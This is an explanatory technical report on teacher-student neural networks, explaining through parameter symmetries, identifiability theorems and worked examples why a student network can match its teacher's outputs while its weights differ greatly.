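# Why a trained network can match a function without recovering the true weights

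## Two ways a trained network can match its teacher

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. When the examples come from another network whose weights stay fixed, the newly trained network can match the original in its outputs or in its weights. It can reproduce the outputs almost perfectly while its weights stay far from the original's. This matters to anyone who fits a network to data and then interprets its weights as a description of whatever produced the data, such as another network, a brain circuit or a law of physics.

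### The teacher-student setting

Much of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. An input x, which is a list of numbers, goes to a row of units called hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the entries of x by its own input weights, adds up the results together with a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the neurons produce:

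f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j, bⱼ is its bias and aⱼ is its output weight. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1.

In the teacher-student setting, researchers fix the weights of one such network, the teacher, feed it inputs and record its outputs. They then train a second network, the student, on the recorded pairs, without using the teacher's weights. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) used this setting to analyse how a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, learns from noisy examples of a rule defined by a reference perceptron. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, applied it to networks with hidden layers to study why very large networks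 still perform well on new inputs.

The teacher-student setting is attractive because the experimenter knows the true weights. With ordinary data nobody knows them, or even whether a network is the right kind of description. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, point out that the setting supplies a minimal set of parameters for the function by construction. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, add that researchers can check claims numerically, and sometimes prove them, where in less artificial settings they could do neither. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, a copy of the teacher's weights is at least one perfect solution, so a failure to recover the weights cannot be due to the student being too small.

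The teacher-student setup is somewhat artificial. Most theoretical studies draw the teacher's weights at random, but Sandbrink and colleagues note that trained networks have much more structured weights. They also found that how often students reach the teacher's function depends heavily on how similar the teacher's neurons are to one another, so a result for random teachers may not apply to other teachers.

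The student and teacher need not be the same size. The width ratio ρ is the number of student hidden neurons divided by the number of teacher hidden neurons. A network is over-parameterised when it has more hidden neurons or weights than the smallest network that computes the same function. If the teacher has no redundant neurons, every student with ρ above 1 is over-parameterised. Many authors instead use the word for a network with more weights than training examples. Goldt and colleagues prefer the comparison with the teacher because they consider the number of examples a poorly justified yardstick for non-linear functions. This report uses their definition.

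### Function error and raw parameter distance

Judging how well a student network matches its teacher takes two measurements. The first, function error, is the average difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, usually the average squared difference. Its value depends on which inputs are included in the average, so it means little unless those inputs are specified.

Training reduces function error on the training inputs. Researchers differ on how small this error must be. Sandbrink and colleagues count a student as successful only when it falls below 10⁻¹⁸, while other experiments stop at errors many orders of magnitude higher. In machine learning, function error on new inputs of the same kind is called test error or generalisation error. Couto and colleagues compute it exactly by averaging over all inputs that a normal distribution could generate.

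Agreement on all inputs is a stronger condition than a small average disagreement over normally distributed inputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For continuous functions, an average disagreement of exactly zero implies agreement everywhere. But a small average can hide large disagreements far from the centre of the distribution, where inputs are so rare that they barely affect the average.

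Raw parameter distance compares the weights themselves. Write out the student's weights and the teacher's in the same order, subtract entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

distance = √ Σᵢ (student weightᵢ − teacher weightᵢ)²

This measure doesn't reflect what the weights do. It also can't be computed when the student is wider than the teacher, because the two lists of weights then have different lengths. A fair comparison requires changing the measure, but the original version is enough to show the problem.

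### Same function, different weights

The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden neuron, no bias, and an activation function that returns its input unchanged. It computes f(x) = a·b·x, where b is the input weight and a is the output weight. A teacher with weights (a, b) = (2, 3) computes 6x, and so does a student with weights (1, 6). The function error is zero for every input, but the raw distance between the two sets of weights is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2.

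Other students make the mismatch between the two measurements plainer.

| Student weights (a, b) | Function | Distance from the teacher (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 6x | 3.16 |
| (−2, −3) | 6x | 7.21 |
| (0.1, 60) | 6x | 57.03 |
| (2.1, 3) | 6.3x | 0.10 |

The student whose weights are closest to the teacher's is the only one in the table that computes the wrong function. Students that match the teacher's function exactly can have weights arbitrarily far from the teacher's, because a can shrink towards zero as long as b grows to compensate. *Get rich quick* (2024) describes the general form of this example, with many inputs instead of one. If the data are rich enough, exactly one function fits best, but the weights that produce it form a hyperbola with two branches, one for positive a and one for negative a.

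More data cannot identify the teacher's weights here. For any given input, every point on the hyperbola gives the same output, so a student at (1, 6) would still match the teacher after a million more examples. The data determine only the product, a·b = 6.

### Same data, different functions

Now suppose a network has two inputs and no hidden layer, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. The teacher has weights (1, 2), so its output on these examples is x₁ + 2x₁ = 3x₁. A student with weights (3, 0) also outputs 3x₁, so its training error is zero even though its raw distance from the teacher is about 2.8.

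The teacher and student are different functions that agree only on the line x₁ = x₂, where the data lie. The teacher's output minus the student's is 2(x₂ − x₁). For the input (1, 0), the teacher gives 1 and the student gives 3; for (0, 1), the teacher gives 2 and the student gives 0. Testing on held-out examples would not reveal this difference, because those examples lie on the same line.

One example off the line is enough to determine both weights. If the teacher's output for (1, 0) is 1, then w₁ = 1, and since the other examples already fix w₁ + w₂ at 3, w₂ must be 2. So this gap comes from the limited range of the data more than from the number of examples. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) explains that, for models in biology, more samples of the same kind cannot distinguish between models that predict those samples identically.

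Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, distinguish functional symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the network's function, from loss symmetries, which are changes that preserve the training error. Every functional symmetry is also a loss symmetry, but some loss symmetries change the function. Halving a while doubling b is a functional symmetry, whereas adding 2 to w₁ while subtracting 2 from w₂ is only a loss symmetry, because it changes the function but not the error on this dataset.

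Biologists who fit differential equations make a similar distinction. In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, Alsammani (2026) calls a parameter structurally non-identifiable when even ideal, noise-free observations cannot determine it, and treats failures due to finite or noisy data as a practical problem. The product a·b is a clear structural case. The two-input example can be either. If an experimenter can set x₂ separately from x₁, the problem is practical and one new measurement resolves it. If the only available inputs are always equal, no amount of data can separate the weights, so the problem is structural.

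Larger networks can also agree on the data without agreeing everywhere. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, trained ten networks from different random starting weights on noise-free data from a single one-dimensional function. The networks agreed within the range of the training data, but their predictions tended to diverge outside it. Widening the training range only moved the place where this happened.

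Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem with images in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, and could also measure the weights. Their teacher had 512 hidden neurons and about 407,000 parameters. They recorded its outputs on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST and trained students with ρ = 4 to reproduce them. The training error fell to about 0.0001, but the error on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, was about 5, or roughly 50,000 times larger.

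The weights were wrong too. Beiser and colleagues reduced the students to a single network and compared its neurons with the teacher's by cosine distance, which is 0 when two weight vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The average distance was 0.715. They then tripled the number of inputs to 180,000 in two ways. With randomly rotated digits, the worst-matched neuron still had a distance of 0.87. With random noise that either raised every pixel of an image or lowered every pixel, the average distance fell to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The noise moved the teacher's neurons through a wider range of values than the rotations did.

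### Where the gap comes from

Four sources can separate a student's weights from its teacher's, and they often act together.

Different weights can give the same function in a·b·x because of exact symmetries. The number of these symmetries grows quickly with network size. Couto and colleagues count (Nᵢ + 1)·Nₕ weights in a linear network with Nᵢ inputs, Nₕ hidden neurons and one output, but only Nᵢ combinations of those weights affect the function. With 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the network has 1,100 weights for a function that 10 numbers describe completely. Non-linear networks have fewer symmetries, but reordering their hidden neurons, for example, still never changes the output.

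Some changes to the weights alter the function only slightly. Suppose that in the two-input example x₂ typically differs from x₁ by 0.01. The data now determine both weights in principle, but the student at (3, 0) has an average squared error of only 0.0004, which a little noise in the recorded outputs would hide. Couto and colleagues found similarly small effects in networks with an S-shaped activation function. Near the teacher's weights, the error rose in every direction they examined, but in most directions it rose very slowly, and more slowly still in larger networks.

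A training set can have too few examples or cover too narrow a range of inputs, as the diagonal line and the MNIST digits both show. The number of examples needed to match the function can differ from the number needed to recover the weights.

When many solutions are equally good, the starting weights help determine which one training reaches. In the a·b·x network, each small training step changes a by some multiple of b, and b by the same multiple of a. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, a² − b² therefore stays constant. Nguyen and Montúfar study conserved quantities of this type. A student that starts at (0, 2.24) ends at the teacher's own weights, (2, 3), while one that starts at (0, 5.92) ends at (1, 6). In the two-input example, both weights receive identical changes, so w₁ − w₂ stays fixed, and a student that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), although (1,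 2) and (3, 0) fit the data equally well.

### When weights count as evidence

People have practical reasons to ask when learned weights are evidence about what produced the data. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) mentions neuroscientists who hope to infer a circuit's wiring from recordings of its activity, and attackers who could do more damage to a deployed AI model if they had its exact parameters. A network that only behaves like the original is not enough for either purpose.

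Good predictions on held-out data are not enough to tell how a network matches its teacher. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that common training procedures can produce many models that test equally well but behave very differently in use, with examples ranging from medical imaging to genomics.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets under Newton's laws, so they knew the true process. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the orbits, and it did so accurately even for solar systems absent from its training data. But when they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different slices of the data. Although the test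 examined how the network extrapolates and did not look at its individual weights, it is evidence against the idea that accurate prediction forces a network to adopt the mechanism behind the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause, reports that the problem persisted with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens, the units into which such models divide their data.

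Misreading a fitted model can do harm, because the model that fits best can get the direction of a treatment's effect wrong. Van Aalst and colleagues simulated patients in whom a drug lowers blood pressure, then fitted models with different sets of input variables. The best-fitting model included a variable that distorted the drug's apparent effect, and it predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure.

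Even if the data determine a unique set of weights, those weights may not describe the process that generated the data. Rowan gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. With enough data, the line's slope and intercept are unique, but the curve has no constant slope. In a teacher-student experiment, the researcher rules out this mismatch by giving both networks the same form. When the system being modeled is a brain or a planet, researchers have to argue that the model has the same form as the system.

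## How to compare two sets of weights fairly

The raw distance between a student's weights and a teacher's includes differences that don't affect the output. A fair comparison removes those differences and measures what is left, the aligned parameter distance. This requires a list of the parameter symmetries, which are the changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for networks with one hidden layer, and a test for whether two networks differ only by the symmetries on it.

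Write z for the total that reaches a hidden neuron, z = w·x + b. The neuron then contributes a·σ(z) to the output.

### Symmetries that need no extra neurons

Every network has the permutation symmetry. The output is a sum over neurons, and the order of a sum does not matter:

a₁σ(z₁) + a₂σ(z₂) = a₂σ(z₂) + a₁σ(z₁)

Ten different neurons have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same function.

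The sign flip applies to odd activation functions, those with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. Reversing the sign of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weight changes nothing:

a·σ(z) = (−a)·σ(−z)

The signs of each neuron's weights can flip independently, so ten tanh neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns for each of their 10! orderings. About 3.7 billion weight settings therefore compute the same function.

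Positive scaling applies to ReLU, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's total by a positive number c multiplies its activity by c. Dividing the output weight by c cancels the effect:

a·σ(z) = (a/c)·σ(c·z), for any c > 0

Permutations and flips produce separate copies of a network, while scaling produces a continuous, unbounded curve of copies. Theiss and colleagues checked the activation functions in JAX, a widely used programming library, and found the scaling symmetry only in ReLU, leaky ReLU (which keeps a small slope for negative inputs) and the identity function.

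### Symmetries that use spare neurons

An over-parameterised student has further freedom, because several of its neurons can share work that one could do, or do work that comes to nothing. Duplicated neurons have the same input weights and bias and split an output weight between them:

a·σ(z) = a′·σ(z) + a″·σ(z), whenever a′ + a″ = a

One of the two shares can be negative. A teacher neuron with output weight 2 could appear in the student as two copies with output weights 100 and −98.

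A cancelling group also consists of neurons with identical input weights and bias, but their output weights add up to zero:

a₁σ(z) + a₂σ(z) + … = (a₁ + a₂ + …)·σ(z) = 0

The smallest such group is a single neuron with output weight zero. Its input weights can take any value, so they carry no information about the teacher.

A constant neuron has input weights of zero, so it contributes the same number, a·σ(b), for every input. Adding one shifts the output by that number, so the function stays the same only if other constant terms or an output bias cancel the shift.

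Linear groups arise when the activation function is the sum of an even function e, with e(−z) = e(z), and a linear term mz. ReLU qualifies, since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. Take two neurons with opposite input weights and biases, and with opposite output weights. Their even parts cancel and a linear function remains:

a·σ(z) − a·σ(−z) = 2am·z

For ReLU, m is 1/2, so ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. One such pair of neurons adds a linear term to the function, but the terms from several pairs can sum to zero. Because a·ReLU(z) = a·ReLU(−z) + a·z, a neuron's mirror image can also replace it if other neurons supply the linear term a·z.

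The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, is a constant plus an odd function, so the two outputs of a mirror pair add up to a constant: σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. These symmetries depend on the network's activation function, as the classification by Theiss and colleagues shows.

| Activation function | Symmetries besides permutation, duplicates, cancelling groups and constant neurons |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Positive scaling, linear groups |
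| GELU, SiLU, softplus | Linear groups |
| tanh, softsign | Sign flip |
| Sigmoid | Constant groups |
| ELU, SELU, Mish | None |

### What a student with zero error can contain

The catalogue of ways to change a network without changing its function might be incomplete, so a perfect student could differ from the teacher in ways it doesn't list. Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that the catalogue is complete in one setting. Their networks had one hidden layer and no biases, and the teacher was irreducible, meaning that parameter symmetries could not turn it into a narrower network with the same function. The student's average error had to be exactly zero over inputs covering the whole input space. The activation function had to be smooth, with infinitely many non-zero derivatives of both even and odd order at zero, which rules out any simple relation between σ(z) and σ(−z).

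Under these assumptions, every neuron in a zero-error student is either a copy of a teacher neuron or a member of a cancelling group. Each teacher neuron has at least one copy, and the output weights of its copies add up to the teacher neuron's output weight. So every zero-error student, however wide, contains the teacher's input weights, but it is difficult to tell them apart from the input weights of the cancelling groups.

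The assumptions exclude ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and GELU, and most networks use one of these. Martinelli and colleagues extended the framework to these functions in 2024, in the paper that introduced Expand-and-Cluster, a method for recovering a teacher's weights from wide students. A perfect student can also contain linear groups and mirror images of teacher neurons if the activation function is even plus linear, or constant groups if it is constant plus odd. But Theiss and colleagues point out that the extension does not prove that this longer list of what a perfect student can contain is complete.

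Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have only one class of symmetries beyond the immediate ones, and that it comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The proof uses the kink in ReLU at zero. Earlier complete classifications required smooth activation functions.

### A worked comparison

To compare two sets of weights, first normalise each neuron. For a ReLU neuron, divide the input weights and bias by their combined length and multiply the output weight by the same length. For a tanh neuron, flip the signs of all its weights and its bias if its first non-zero input weight is negative. Then merge neurons with the same input weights and bias by adding their output weights, and delete any neuron whose output weight is now zero. Normalising has to come before merging because two ReLU neurons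 can be duplicates that differ only in scale. Finally, match the remaining neurons to the teacher's using the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, and measure that distance.

For example, suppose a ReLU teacher has two inputs, two neurons and no biases. One neuron has input weights w = (1, 0) and output weight a = 2, and the other has w = (0, 1) and a = −1, so the teacher computes 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). The steps apply to a student with three neurons as follows.

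| Student neuron | After normalising | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| w = (0, 4), a = −0.25 | w = (0, 1), a = −1 | w = (0, 1), a = −1 |
| w = (1, 0), a = 0.5 | w = (1, 0), a = 0.5 | w = (1, 0), a = 2 |
| w = (3, 0), a = 0.5 | w = (1, 0), a = 1.5 | (joined to the row above) |

No neuron cancels. Matching swaps the order of the two remaining neurons, and the aligned distance is 0. Padding the teacher with a third neuron of all zeros and comparing the original lists entry by entry would have given a distance of 5.96.

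Theiss and colleagues' criterion gives the same result without rewriting the student. Each neuron has a hyperplane, the set of inputs where z = 0 and the neuron switches on or off (a line when there are two inputs). For each hyperplane, we add up ‖w‖a over all the neurons that share it, where ‖w‖ is the length of the input weights, including the bias if there is one. We then compare these sums between the two networks, along with the linear remainder, which for ReLU is half the sum of a·z over all neurons, plus the output of any constant neurons. Two ReLU networks are equivalent under the catalogue exactly when all the sums and the remainders match.

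| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Sum on the line x₁ = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Sum on the line x₂ = 0 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 4 × (−0.25) = −1 |
| Linear remainder | ½(2x₁ − x₂) | ½(−x₂ + 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₁) = ½(2x₁ − x₂) |

Each sum corresponds to a jump in the slope of the output. When an input crosses a neuron's hyperplane, the slope jumps by ‖w‖a, and if several neurons share the hyperplane, their jumps add. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that the function determines the total jump on each hyperplane. (The paper leaves the bias out of the length, which only multiplies all the terms on one hyperplane by the same factor.) So if two networks compute the same function, their sums agree, and so must whatever is left over. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the criterion is therefore a complete test of whether two networks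 compute the same function.

The remainder matters because a neuron and its mirror image cause the same jump. If we replace the teacher's first neuron with w = (−1, 0) and a = 2, the sums are still 2 and −1, but the remainder becomes ½(−2x₁ − x₂) and the function changes. For the input (1, 0), the teacher gives 2 and the altered network gives 0.

Mirror images also expose a weakness in the five steps. Consider a student with four neurons:

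2·ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

The last two neurons form a linear group that contributes 2x₁ − x₂, the term missing from the sum of the first two. The student therefore computes the teacher's function, yet none of its neurons has input weights in the same direction as a teacher neuron's. Merging changes nothing because no two neurons share input weights. Matching by direction would pair the teacher's (1, 0) with the student's (2, −1), at a cosine similarity of 0.89, but that neuron belongs to the linear group and has no counterpart in the teacher. The true counterpart of (1, 0) is (−1, 0), which points the opposite way. The criterion still correctly identifies the networks as equivalent, because the sum on the line 2x₁ = x₂ is √5 − √5 = 0, and the other sums and the remainder equal the teacher's.

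This trick works for any ReLU teacher with one output. Reversing all of its neurons changes the output by a single linear function, which one pair of spare neurons can add back. So for activation functions with linear groups, the merging step has to group neurons by hyperplane and track the linear remainder separately.

Sometimes a network can reverse its neurons with none to spare. Theiss and colleagues give the example of the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

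ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Reversing the sign of the input weight and bias of all three neurons gives the same tent, because the linear terms (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1) add up to zero. Both networks are irreducible, since a function with three kinks needs at least three ReLU neurons. Their weights are still 2.83 apart after normalisation and the best possible matching. Ramakrishnan constructs a similar pair with two inputs and uses it to refute a lemma from earlier work on deep ReLU networks. The lemma stated conditions under which permutation and scaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function.

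When two networks are not exactly equivalent, the aligned distance between them depends on how their weights are normalised. Suppose two ReLU neurons both have a single input weight of 1, no bias, and output weights of 100 and 101. If the input weights are scaled to length 1, the neurons are 1 apart. If each neuron's input and output weights are instead scaled to equal size, which is also common, the neurons become (10, 10) and about (10.05, 10.05), only 0.07 apart. An aligned distance therefore means little unless the normalisation is reported with it. Cosine distance, which Beiser and colleagues used for the MNIST students, avoids this problem by ignoring length, but it also ignores errors in the output weights.

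In practice, training stops before the error reaches zero, so duplicate neurons in the student match only approximately. Merging them requires a threshold for how similar two neurons must be, and a loose threshold can merge two distinct teacher neurons into one.

### Matching neurons between large trained networks

For one hidden layer, finding the best pairing is a standard problem called linear assignment, which a computer can solve quickly even for thousands of neurons. Deep networks are harder because reordering one layer also reorders the input weights of the next, so the best pairing in each layer depends on the pairings in the layers next to it.

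Researchers became interested in matching large networks because of a problem with averaging weights, not because of the teacher-student question. When two networks start from different random weights and train on the same task, the average of their weights usually performs badly. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutation is the main reason. If one network's neurons were suitably reordered, the training error would stay low along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights. A rise in error along that line is called a barrier.

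Ainsworth and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with three matching algorithms, called Git Re-Basin. One compares the activity of neurons on the same inputs, another compares their weights directly, and the third searches for the permutation that gives the lowest error at the midpoint between the two trained networks. They removed the barrier between separately trained ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. This worked only when the networks were wide, and they also constructed a case in which no permutation removes the barrier. Later in 2022 Jordan and colleagues found that much of the remaining barrier arises because averaging the networks shrinks the variation in the hidden neurons' activity. Restoring that variation cut the barrier by 60% to 100% in their experiments. In 2025 Theus and colleagues allowed more general changes of coordinates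 as well as permutations, and found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained transformers, including GPT-2 models.

These experiments made neuron matching practical for large networks, but the absence of an error barrier between two networks is weaker evidence that their weights match than a small distance after alignment. Two networks can be far apart even after the best reordering and still have low error at every point between them. Since neither network is a teacher, their agreement also doesn't show that either has recovered the weights that generated the data.

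### When the function determines the weights

A network's weights are identifiable when any other network with the same shape and function differs from it only by a stated list of symmetries. The oldest results are for tanh networks. In 1992 Sussmann proved that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer and the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. A network is irreducible if no neuron has a zero output weight, no neuron is constant, and no two neurons have the same input weights and bias up to sign. In 1994 Fefferman extended uniqueness to tanh networks with many layers. Under conditions that exclude special weight settings, the function also determines the number of layers and their widths.

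ReLU networks with one hidden layer come close to this. Ramakrishnan proves that the weight settings whose only symmetries are permutation and positive scaling form a dense set, so there is one arbitrarily near any setting. The tent function is an exception because its linear terms cancel exactly, and a small change to one weight would break the cancellation. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that Petzka and colleagues showed in 2020 that generic weights, which exclude only exceptional coincidences, also have only these symmetries. A ReLU teacher with randomly drawn weights is therefore almost certainly identifiable among students of its own width. Wider students can still match the teacher in other ways because they have spare neurons.

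With more layers, the proofs have to use the pattern of kinks. The kinks from first-layer neurons lie on straight hyperplanes. Those from later layers bend wherever they cross a kink from an earlier layer, so the bends show which neuron is in the earlier layer. In 2020, Rolnick and Kording turned this into a procedure for recovering weights from the function. It works only if the kinks of neighbouring layers cross and every kink is visible in the output.

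In the same year Phuong and Lampert proved that some weight settings are identifiable when no layer is wider than the one before it and the input and hidden layers all have width at least two. They compared those settings only with other generic ones. In 2023 Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gave further conditions for networks whose layers never widen, with examples that the earlier theorem does not cover.

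Grillo and Montúfar removed the restriction to narrowing networks. They prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weight settings, even when these are compared with all other settings, including exceptional ones. "Open" means that each setting in the set is surrounded by a small region of settings that are also identifiable. Permutation and scaling are therefore the only redundancies the architecture forces on every network, so the number of independent directions in which the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A ReLU network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and biases has 1,201 parameters, and its function can vary in 1,101 directions. The function of the linear network with the same layer sizes and no biases can vary in only 10.

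"Most" in that paper's title refers to architectures, not to weight settings within an architecture. The open set of identifiable weights could be a tiny part of the whole. The proof constructs it so that, within a bounded region of inputs, the hyperplanes of each layer run almost parallel without meeting, each layer's kinks cross all those of the layer before, and at least one neuron in every layer is always on, so no kink disappears. The theorem does not imply that random or trained weights have these properties. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of non-identifiable weights, which can vary continuously without changing the function even though no smaller network could compute it.

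A wide trained network can fall outside the identifiable set in several ways. A student that matches a narrower teacher perfectly has spare neurons, whose weights can change without changing the function. Even a network with no spare neurons may have first-layer kinks where every second-layer neuron is off. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that, for generic weights in networks with two hidden layers, the function determines a first-layer hyperplane if at least one second-layer neuron is on somewhere along it. This guarantee doesn't cover hyperplanes along which every second-layer neuron is off.

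Neurons that never switch off cause trouble too. The outputs y₁ and y₂ of a first ReLU layer are never negative, so a second-layer neuron with positive weights is always on and acts as a linear function. It can then absorb the change when a neighbour flips to its mirror image:

ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + ReLU(2y₁ + 2y₂) = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(3y₁ + y₂)

The two sides are equal for all non-negative y₁ and y₂, but their weights differ. The same exchange remains possible after a small change to any of the weights, so this is not a rare coincidence like the tent example. If the signs of a second-layer neuron's two input weights and bias are random, all three will be positive with probability 1/8. That probability falls quickly as the first layer widens.

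Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the weight settings that produce the same function in generic networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck. They also derive an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two such networks are equivalent. Finally, they construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking each pair separately is not enough to show that a deep network is identifiable.

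An attention layer in a transformer mixes information between tokens by replacing each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights in the average depend on scores, which come from the product QKᵀ of the query matrix Q and the key matrix K. Doubling Q and halving K leaves this product unchanged, as does any invertible change of coordinates applied to Q and undone in K, so the function never determines Q and K separately. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves that the function of a stack of softmax attention layers generically determines each layer's score matrix QKᵀ, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the combined effect of all the value matrices, which transform the averaged vectors. A comparison of two attention layers should therefore start from these products.

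Konda's "generically" is stronger than "most" in the ReLU theorem, since it excludes only weight settings that satisfy special polynomial equations, a set with zero volume. However, Konda's model is much simpler than a language model, with one attention head per layer, no mask to hide later tokens, and nothing between the attention layers. In one exception, with two tokens and a score matrix that changes sign when transposed, a layer gives both tokens the same vector, so the scores of all later layers have no effect on the output.

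Even when the theorem applies, the function can provide extremely little evidence about the later layers' weights. Konda measures this using the function's derivatives at zero input. With one softmax layer, derivatives up to order 3 are enough to determine the weights locally. With four layers, derivatives up to order 55 are needed, because those of lower order don't depend on the last score matrix.

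## What a small function error says about the weights

The uniqueness theorems for tanh and ReLU networks assume that two networks compute exactly the same function. Training stops with some error left, and these theorems don't limit how far the student's weights can be from the teacher's when the error is small but not zero. The possible distance depends on the teacher, the student's spare neurons and how we measure the error.

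Let ε be the typical difference between the two networks' outputs, measured as the square root of the average squared difference. If the average squared difference is 0.0001, then ε = 0.01.

### Nearly equal functions with distant weights

A small change to a network's weights causes only a small change in its outputs on any bounded set of inputs. Inverse stability is the converse property that if a function is close to the one a network computes, then some weights for that function are close to the network's own. The definition requires only some such weights because parameter symmetries let different weights compute the same function. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) introduced the term in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* and proved that the property fails for every activation function in practical use.

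Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give an example with two ReLU neurons and two inputs between −1 and 1. All of the teacher's weights are zero, so it always outputs 0. The student computes

f(x) = 100·ReLU(100x₁) − 100·ReLU(100x₁ − 0.0001x₂)

The total inputs to the two neurons differ by at most 0.0001. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the student's output stays within 0.01 of the teacher's. But its largest weights differ from the teacher's by 100.

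No symmetry can bring the two sets of weights closer. The student's slope jumps by 100 × 100 = 10,000 across the line x₁ = 0, and any network that computes the same function must have the same jump. The function has two kink lines and the network has only two neurons, so a single neuron has to produce this jump. The sizes of that neuron's input and output weights therefore multiply to 10,000, and at least one of them is 100 or more. If we replace 100 by a larger number k, and 0.0001 by 1/k², the error shrinks to 1/k while the weights grow to k.

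The student's two neurons nearly cancel each other out. A wider student could copy any teacher and add this pair, and its outputs on these inputs would differ from the teacher's by at most 0.01.

The general proof by Petersen and colleagues also uses functions that are small but very steep, since a network needs large weights to produce steep slopes. They point out that, as a result, the error can become very small during training while the weights are still far from the best ones, and that further progress is then slow because small errors lead to small gradient steps.

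### When a small error does bound the weights

In the thin wedge between the two kink lines, the student's slope is 10,000 and the teacher's is 0, so comparing slopes as well as outputs would reveal the difference. Berner and colleagues prove a bound on weight differences for a restricted class of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. If the slopes of two functions in this class differ by at most s everywhere, the second function can be represented by weights that are each within 4√s of their counterparts in the first network. For example, if the slopes differ by at most 0.0001, these weights differ by at most 0.04, however wide the network is.

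The class excludes the symmetries that would make the bound fail. Each neuron's input and output weights must be equally large, no two neurons can have input weights that point in the same direction, and the last two input weights of every neuron must be positive, which rules out mirror images. The first two conditions exclude no functions, because rescaling and merging neurons can always satisfy them. The third excludes some functions, but adding two constant inputs and one neuron makes it possible to represent them again.

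Duplicate neurons must be excluded because they allow a large weight error even when the function error is small. If a teacher computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁) and a student computes 2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.001·ReLU(x₂), their slopes never differ by more than 0.001. But one of the student's two neurons must compute the x₂ term, so at least one weight differs from the teacher's by 1 or more.

A network can have a low average error on recorded outputs and still have a large slope error somewhere, because a thin wedge can lie between the recorded inputs. Some researchers also train on derivatives, but this requires access to the teacher's derivatives. Berner and colleagues also leave the question open for deep networks, since each ReLU neuron can output zero for half of the inputs it can receive from the previous layer.

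For tanh networks of any depth, outputs alone can bound the distance between two sets of weights if the weights are already close together. Grohs and Trödler (2026) prove this in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* near weight settings they call regular, in which every hidden layer meets Sussmann's conditions for an irreducible network. Near such a setting, the distance between two sets of weights is at most 2/s times the difference between their outputs on suitable sample inputs. Here s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of the sampled outputs with respect to the weights, so it measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small weight change in the direction that affects them least.

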